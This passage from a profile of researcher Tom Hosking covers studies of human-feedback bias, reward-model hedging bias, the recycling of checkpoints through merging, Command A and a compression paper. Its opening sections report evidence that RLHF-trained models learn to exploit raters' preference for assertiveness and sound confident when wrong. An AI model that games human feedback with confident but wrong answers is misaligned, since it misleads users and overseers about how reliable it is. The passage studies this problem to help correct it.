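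Both models had learned from human preferences. According to the paper, Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores, whereas Llama 2 had learned "on-policy", meaning that it generated new responses during training and received rewards for them. The comparison therefore can't show how a model trained on human feedback differs from one trained without it. At best it suggests that on-policy training leads a model to exploit people's preference for assertiveness more. That is plausible, given what happened to the question generators in 2019, but one pair of models can't establish it.

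Llama 2 wasn't always assertive, either. When asked how to make sloe gin, without any instruction about style, it warned that this might be illegal and advised against it. When told to be assertive, it opened with "Ah, sloe gin!" and praised the drink. Hosking and his co-authors saw such swings as a sign that RLHF may have taught the model to look compliant at the expense of being useful. That is a different problem from always sounding confident, and the single plot doesn't separate the two.

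The study also has a conflict of interest. Two of the three authors worked for the company whose model came out as the most "humble", the paper's word for a model that people rate highly without finding it assertive. Hosking had been an intern there, though possibly only for this project. The team did publish its code and data, so others can check the plot. The authors say that a proper test would start from equivalent base models. Without that test, the RLHF claim is a reasonable hypothesis, but it has much weaker support than the finding about missed errors.

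### Hosking's view of the remedies

In June 2024, Hosking explained the study to a wider audience in the article for Prolific. Prolific had supplied the raters and sells that service to AI developers, so it had an interest in an article recommending better human feedback. The article is still not an advertisement, since Hosking calls human feedback "flawed and biased" and says that recruiting through Prolific was straightforward but setting up the rating interface took more work.

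Hosking suggests two remedies. The first is to get better ratings by paying raters properly, training them, defining the criteria precisely and using several raters with different backgrounds. He doubts that this is enough, because assertiveness is unlikely to be the only thing that misleads raters, and "it seems an impossible task to try to find them all". The second is to measure something closer to what developers want. "Human feedback captures how pleasing model outputs are", Hosking writes, whereas people probably want them to be useful. The paper also suggests measuring usefulness under real-world conditions, but neither text includes a method for doing so. Usefulness may take weeks to show, and a user who never discovers a false statement will report that the answer helped.

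In the thesis, finished the same year, Hosking cites the study as a warning but still treats human evaluation as the best way to measure how well a model performs. Hosking asked about each quality separately in the thesis, which avoids hiding the differences between qualities in a single score but doesn't remove the bias from assertiveness. The 2023 study found that bias in ratings of a single quality, factual accuracy.

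Bartolo returned to the subject in the Cambridge talk in November 2024, which covered what optimising for human feedback does to a model. The references for *Reasoning, Robustness, and Human Feedback in AI* (2025), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview with Bartolo, include the 2023 paper.

### Later tests

Hosking's article ended with open questions. If a reward model learns to predict biased scores, does it amplify the bias, or add new ones? Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard benchmark. They took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two ways, either directly or after a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". If r is the reward, a sensible model should rank the versions like this:

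r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

All five reversed the last step, significantly preferring a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a language model on such rewards could teach it to drop its hedges even when it is likely to be wrong. The experiment changes only the hedge, so it isolates tone better than the 2023 study did. It doesn't include human raters or assistants trained on these rewards, so it supports one link in Hosking's argument about RLHF but doesn't test the final one.

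Fein and colleagues also found a fairly cheap correction. They averaged a reward model's internal activations for hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activations h before the model computed its reward:

h_new = h − (p · h)p

This significantly reduced the bias in all five models. Afterwards, the models still preferred the direct version when they picked the right answer, but preferred the hedged version when they picked the wrong one. A developer who knows about this bias can therefore reduce it.

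Evidence from people is less direct, because *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tested confidence labels rather than tone of voice, and trusting a label is sensible if it is usually right. Participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers labelled as high or low confidence. Their average rating was 3.77 for answers labelled high and 3.62 for answers labelled low. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, a gap of almost exactly the same size. The label therefore affected accuracy ratings about as much as actual correctness did, though both effects were small, at roughly a sixth of a standard deviation.

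Reward models also seem to have biases that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of responses that differed in one feature and found that preference models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. For vagueness and jargon, the models' choices differed from human judgements in more than half of cases. Better raters wouldn't necessarily fix this, because some of the error arises after people give their ratings. The 2023 paper had raised this possibility, since it examined only the ratings.

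Hosking's doubt that every bias can be found also looks well founded. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the usual preference for long answers, penalised length and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their own correction worked for hedging and length but not for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this is a general problem because reward models rely on several misleading features that tend to occur together, so when developers suppress one, training pushes the language model towards the others.

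## Work at Cohere, from 2024 to the present

Hosking may have moved to Cohere before 7 June 2024, when Prolific published Hosking's article on human feedback. The introduction describes all three of the study's authors as "of Cohere". But the byline is "Dr Tom Hosking", seven months before Edinburgh awarded the doctorate, so these labels are too unreliable to date the move. The first firm evidence is from December 2024, when *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them* by Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave Cohere as Hosking's only affiliation. Hosking also wrote on Bluesky about leading the merging work for two Cohere models, Command A and the smaller Command R7B. R7B has December 2024 in its name on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If the post is right, Hosking had probably been working at Cohere for some time by then.

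None of these sources gives his job title. The latest source confirming that he works at Cohere is his Bluesky profile from November 2025. Cohere announced a merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha in April 2026, so the company's name or structure may have changed since.

Cohere sells its models to businesses, with an emphasis on security, according to its job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Post-Training*. Customers can run some of its models on their own hardware.

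### Averaging models

Model merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. The ingredients are usually checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters from some point in training. The simplest method is a weighted average:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Nθ_N

Here θ₁ is the full list of the first checkpoint's parameters and α₁ is its weight. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose two checkpoints have only two parameters each, (2, 6) and (4, 2), and the first gets a weight of 0.75. The merged model is 0.75 × (2, 6) + 0.25 × (4, 2) = (2.5, 5). Real models have billions of parameters, but the arithmetic is the same and requires no further training. The result is a single model the same size as each checkpoint, so running it takes no more compute than running one checkpoint.

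It isn't obvious that this should work, since averaging the bytes of two good computer programs would produce garbage. It probably works because the checkpoints share much of their training, so their parameters are similar enough to blend.

### Recycling rejected checkpoints

Developers make many versions of a large model and discard most of them. Khalifa and colleagues, with Hosking as the fourth of nine authors, tested whether merging could make the discarded versions useful. They used 16 checkpoints with 104 billion parameters each. Eight came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and eight from preference optimisation, in which it learns from comparisons between answers.

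The checkpoints showed trade-offs between skills. The checkpoint with the highest programming score solved 64.0% of the problems in a Python test but followed only 56.5% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as word limits. The checkpoint with the highest IFEval score reached 72.0% on that test but 56.8% on programming. Across all 16 checkpoints, programming scores had a rank correlation of −0.35 with instruction following and −0.40 with multistep reasoning. With so few checkpoints, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance, although earlier research had also found that preference training can harm other skills.

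The team chose the weights using an evolutionary search algorithm called CMA-ES. It starts from equal weights, tries a new set, merges the checkpoints with those weights and tests the result. It then shifts its search towards the sets that scored well. Each search ran for 50 rounds, and the score was the plain average across the chosen tests. The table shows that average for three pairs of tests.

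| Tests | Best single checkpoint | All 16, equal weights | Best checkpoint on each test, averaged | Searched weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and instructions | 64.4 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 68.0 |
| Programming and reasoning | 40.5 | 42.7 | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Knowledge and instructions | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 52.1 |

The searched merge beat the best single checkpoint every time, by 2.1 to 3.9 points. On programming and instruction following, it scored 63.0 and 73.0, nearly matching the best checkpoint for programming and slightly beating the best one for instruction following. But roughly half of each gain came from averaging all 16 checkpoints with equal weights, which needs no search.

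Some of the other half is probably luck. The search chose its weights by their scores on these same tests, so each figure in the last column is the best of dozens of attempts. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so the one-point lead over the best instruction follower amounts to about five prompts. Khalifa and colleagues therefore also ran two tests that the search had not used. The merge tuned for programming and instructions scored 32.3 on a second programming test and 8.07 out of 10 for conversation. Averaging the best checkpoint on each original test gave 32.3 and 8.38. The search did no obvious damage on the new tests, but its advantage didn't carry over to them.

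On each of three tests (programming, following instructions and maths), the merge found by the search came close to the best single checkpoint for that test. The team estimates that the whole procedure takes about 10% of the computation needed to train one model.

Surprisingly, the best merges gave some weight to almost all of the checkpoints, and even in the three-test case the top five merges each used at least nine. One checkpoint, trained on code, answered every question with code and scored 0% on reasoning. It still got a weight of 0.09 in the best merge for programming and reasoning, more than an equal share of 0.0625. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that a checkpoint's own score is a poor guide to its value in a merge.

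That conclusion needs some care because the search began with every checkpoint included, and 50 rounds aren't many for adjusting 16 weights, so some useless checkpoints may have stayed in. A separate experiment gives better evidence for using many checkpoints. The team repeated the search with the best 2, 4, 8 and 16, and searches over 8 or 16 tended to find better merges than those over 2 or 4.

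### Command A: six experts in one model

Three months later, Cohere described a commercial use of merging in *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model designed for business tasks in 23 languages. The report lists more than 200 authors alphabetically, without their roles. The list confirms that Hosking worked on the project, but the claim that he led the merging comes from the Bluesky post.

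Cohere first trained one model to follow instructions. It then fine-tuned six copies separately as experts in code, safety, maths, multilingual work, long documents and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering from documents the system has looked up. Cohere merged the six, trained six new experts from the result using preferences or automatic checks of correctness, and merged those too. A final stage called polishing improved the model's style and its appeal to human raters.

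This arrangement let teams work in parallel, each with its own data and training method, and let Cohere adjust the balance between skills afterwards by changing the weights. The merged model scored an average of 1.8% lower than the experts. Most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's, and some rose. Merging preserved RAG and general skills best and code worst.

On a standard set of programming problems, the code expert averaged 77.5 across six languages and the finished Command A averaged 76.2. Scores in some individual languages changed much more than the average. JavaScript fell from 79.9 to 64.6, while Java rose from 76.2 to 86.0. Polishing also took place between the two measurements, so merging may not have caused either change.

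Cohere chose the weights largely by hand, even though the recycling paper had argued against this. Its engineers raised an expert's weight when the merge was weak in that expert's field, then tried small variations around the best candidate. They found the effects on that field "fairly intuitive", but the side effects on other fields were harder to predict.

The two findings are compatible because the merged models were different. The recycling paper merged generalists with overlapping skills, so it was hard to tell what each would add. It is much easier to tell what a maths expert will add. Cohere also tracked about 500 measurements, and testing a merge takes far more computation than making one. An automatic search that needs dozens of full evaluations is therefore much less attractive, especially when the experts keep changing.

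Much of the work was on making the experts compatible. Cohere made merges that left out one expert at a time, to find any that were harming the others. Even small differences in the formatting of the experts' shared training data could cause problems. Mixing some data from other fields into each expert's training helped. The strongest maths model was sometimes the wrong one to merge. Cohere concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than any one expert's peak performance.

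Merging can also produce parameters that are close to good ones but not quite right. A little extra training, with steps 10 to 20 times smaller than usual, raised many scores to the expert's level or above.

Polishing had a much larger effect on people's preferences. In blind comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, it raised the merged model's win rate from 43.2% to 50.4% on general tasks, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning tasks and from 30.0% to 46.8% on coding tasks, counting a tie as half a win.

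These gains are hard to interpret for the reason Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo gave in 2023. Polishing trained the model to score well on a reward model based on human preferences, and people then evaluated it by choosing the answers they preferred. A model could do better by giving better answers, by sounding better, or both. Cohere took some precautions. Its preference data favoured correct answers for maths and programs that passed their tests for code. The raters had special training, scored each answer separately and could mark common failures before choosing a winner. This evaluation is closer to Hosking's advice than a preference score alone, but it doesn't rule out a bias towards confident prose.

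### Training as compression

Hosking's newest paper in ML Anthology, an index of machine learning research, is *Learning Is Forgetting*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026. In it, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression, in which the model keeps what helps it predict the next stretch of text and loses much of the rest. An MP3 file is small for a similar reason, because it leaves out sounds that people can barely hear.

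Several of Hosking's collaborators at Cohere had been at Edinburgh. Henry Conklin, the compression paper's lead author, wrote a 2025 thesis there that supplied the paper's measuring method. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, its last author, had also been at Edinburgh, as had Tom Sherborne, who worked on the recycling paper and had written a paper with Hosking and Lapata in 2023. All three are on the Command A author list. Hosking is the second of eight authors on the compression paper, but it is unclear which parts of the work Hosking did.

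To measure compression, the team estimated how much a model's internal vectors, Z, reveal about the text it has read, X, and about the text that follows, Y. The quantity is mutual information:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − Σₓ P(x) H(Z | x)

H is entropy, which measures how widely the vectors spread out. The second term is the average spread when the input x stays fixed. To estimate the spread, the team picked 100 random directions and assigned each vector mainly to the directions closest to it. This method is similar to the vector quantisation in Hosking's PhD work, but it makes softer assignments and uses random reference points instead of a learned codebook.

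For example, suppose there are four directions and two equally common words, and the vectors as a whole spread evenly over all four directions. Their entropy is then at its maximum, which the method scales to 1. If one word's vectors use only two of the directions and the other word's vectors use the remaining two, each word has an entropy of 0.5, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both words used all four directions evenly, the mutual information would be 0, because a vector's direction would not help identify which word produced it.

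The paper calls I(X; Z) complexity and I(Y; Z) expressivity. It measures how good the compression is by dividing one by the other:

optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

A value near 1 means that the model keeps little about its input beyond what helps with prediction. The word "optimality" is slightly too strong, because the true limit was too hard to compute for real models and the team used a simpler, looser one. Long passages rarely repeat, so the team also had to work with windows of one to four tokens (words or pieces of words).

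The team followed OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions first gained information and then slowly compressed it, as an earlier theory of neural networks had predicted. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but never compressed much.

The team then compared 47 public models on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction following. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the average benchmark result.

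| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Optimality therefore accounts for about 27% of the variation in the models' rankings, a respectable result for a measure computed from ordinary web text without any benchmark questions. But it did not predict instruction following (correlation 0.07). The 47 models also come from only six families, and related models tend to be similar, so they provide weaker evidence than 47 unrelated models would.

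The best result came from preference information, which measures how well the internal vectors separate answers that raters preferred from answers they rejected. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answers in their data were often the more correct or relevant ones, so a model that can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones would do well on both this measure and the benchmarks. The result therefore doesn't mean that human preferences are a good measure of quality.

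The paper suggests using these measures to choose between checkpoints, since they need only one pass through some text. Cohere lacked an evaluation that took so little compute when it was merging Command A. But large changes to the experts' weights changed Command A's scores by only 2% to 3%, and a measure that explains about a quarter of the variation between very different models probably couldn't rank such similar ones reliably. Conklin and colleagues leave testing this to future work.
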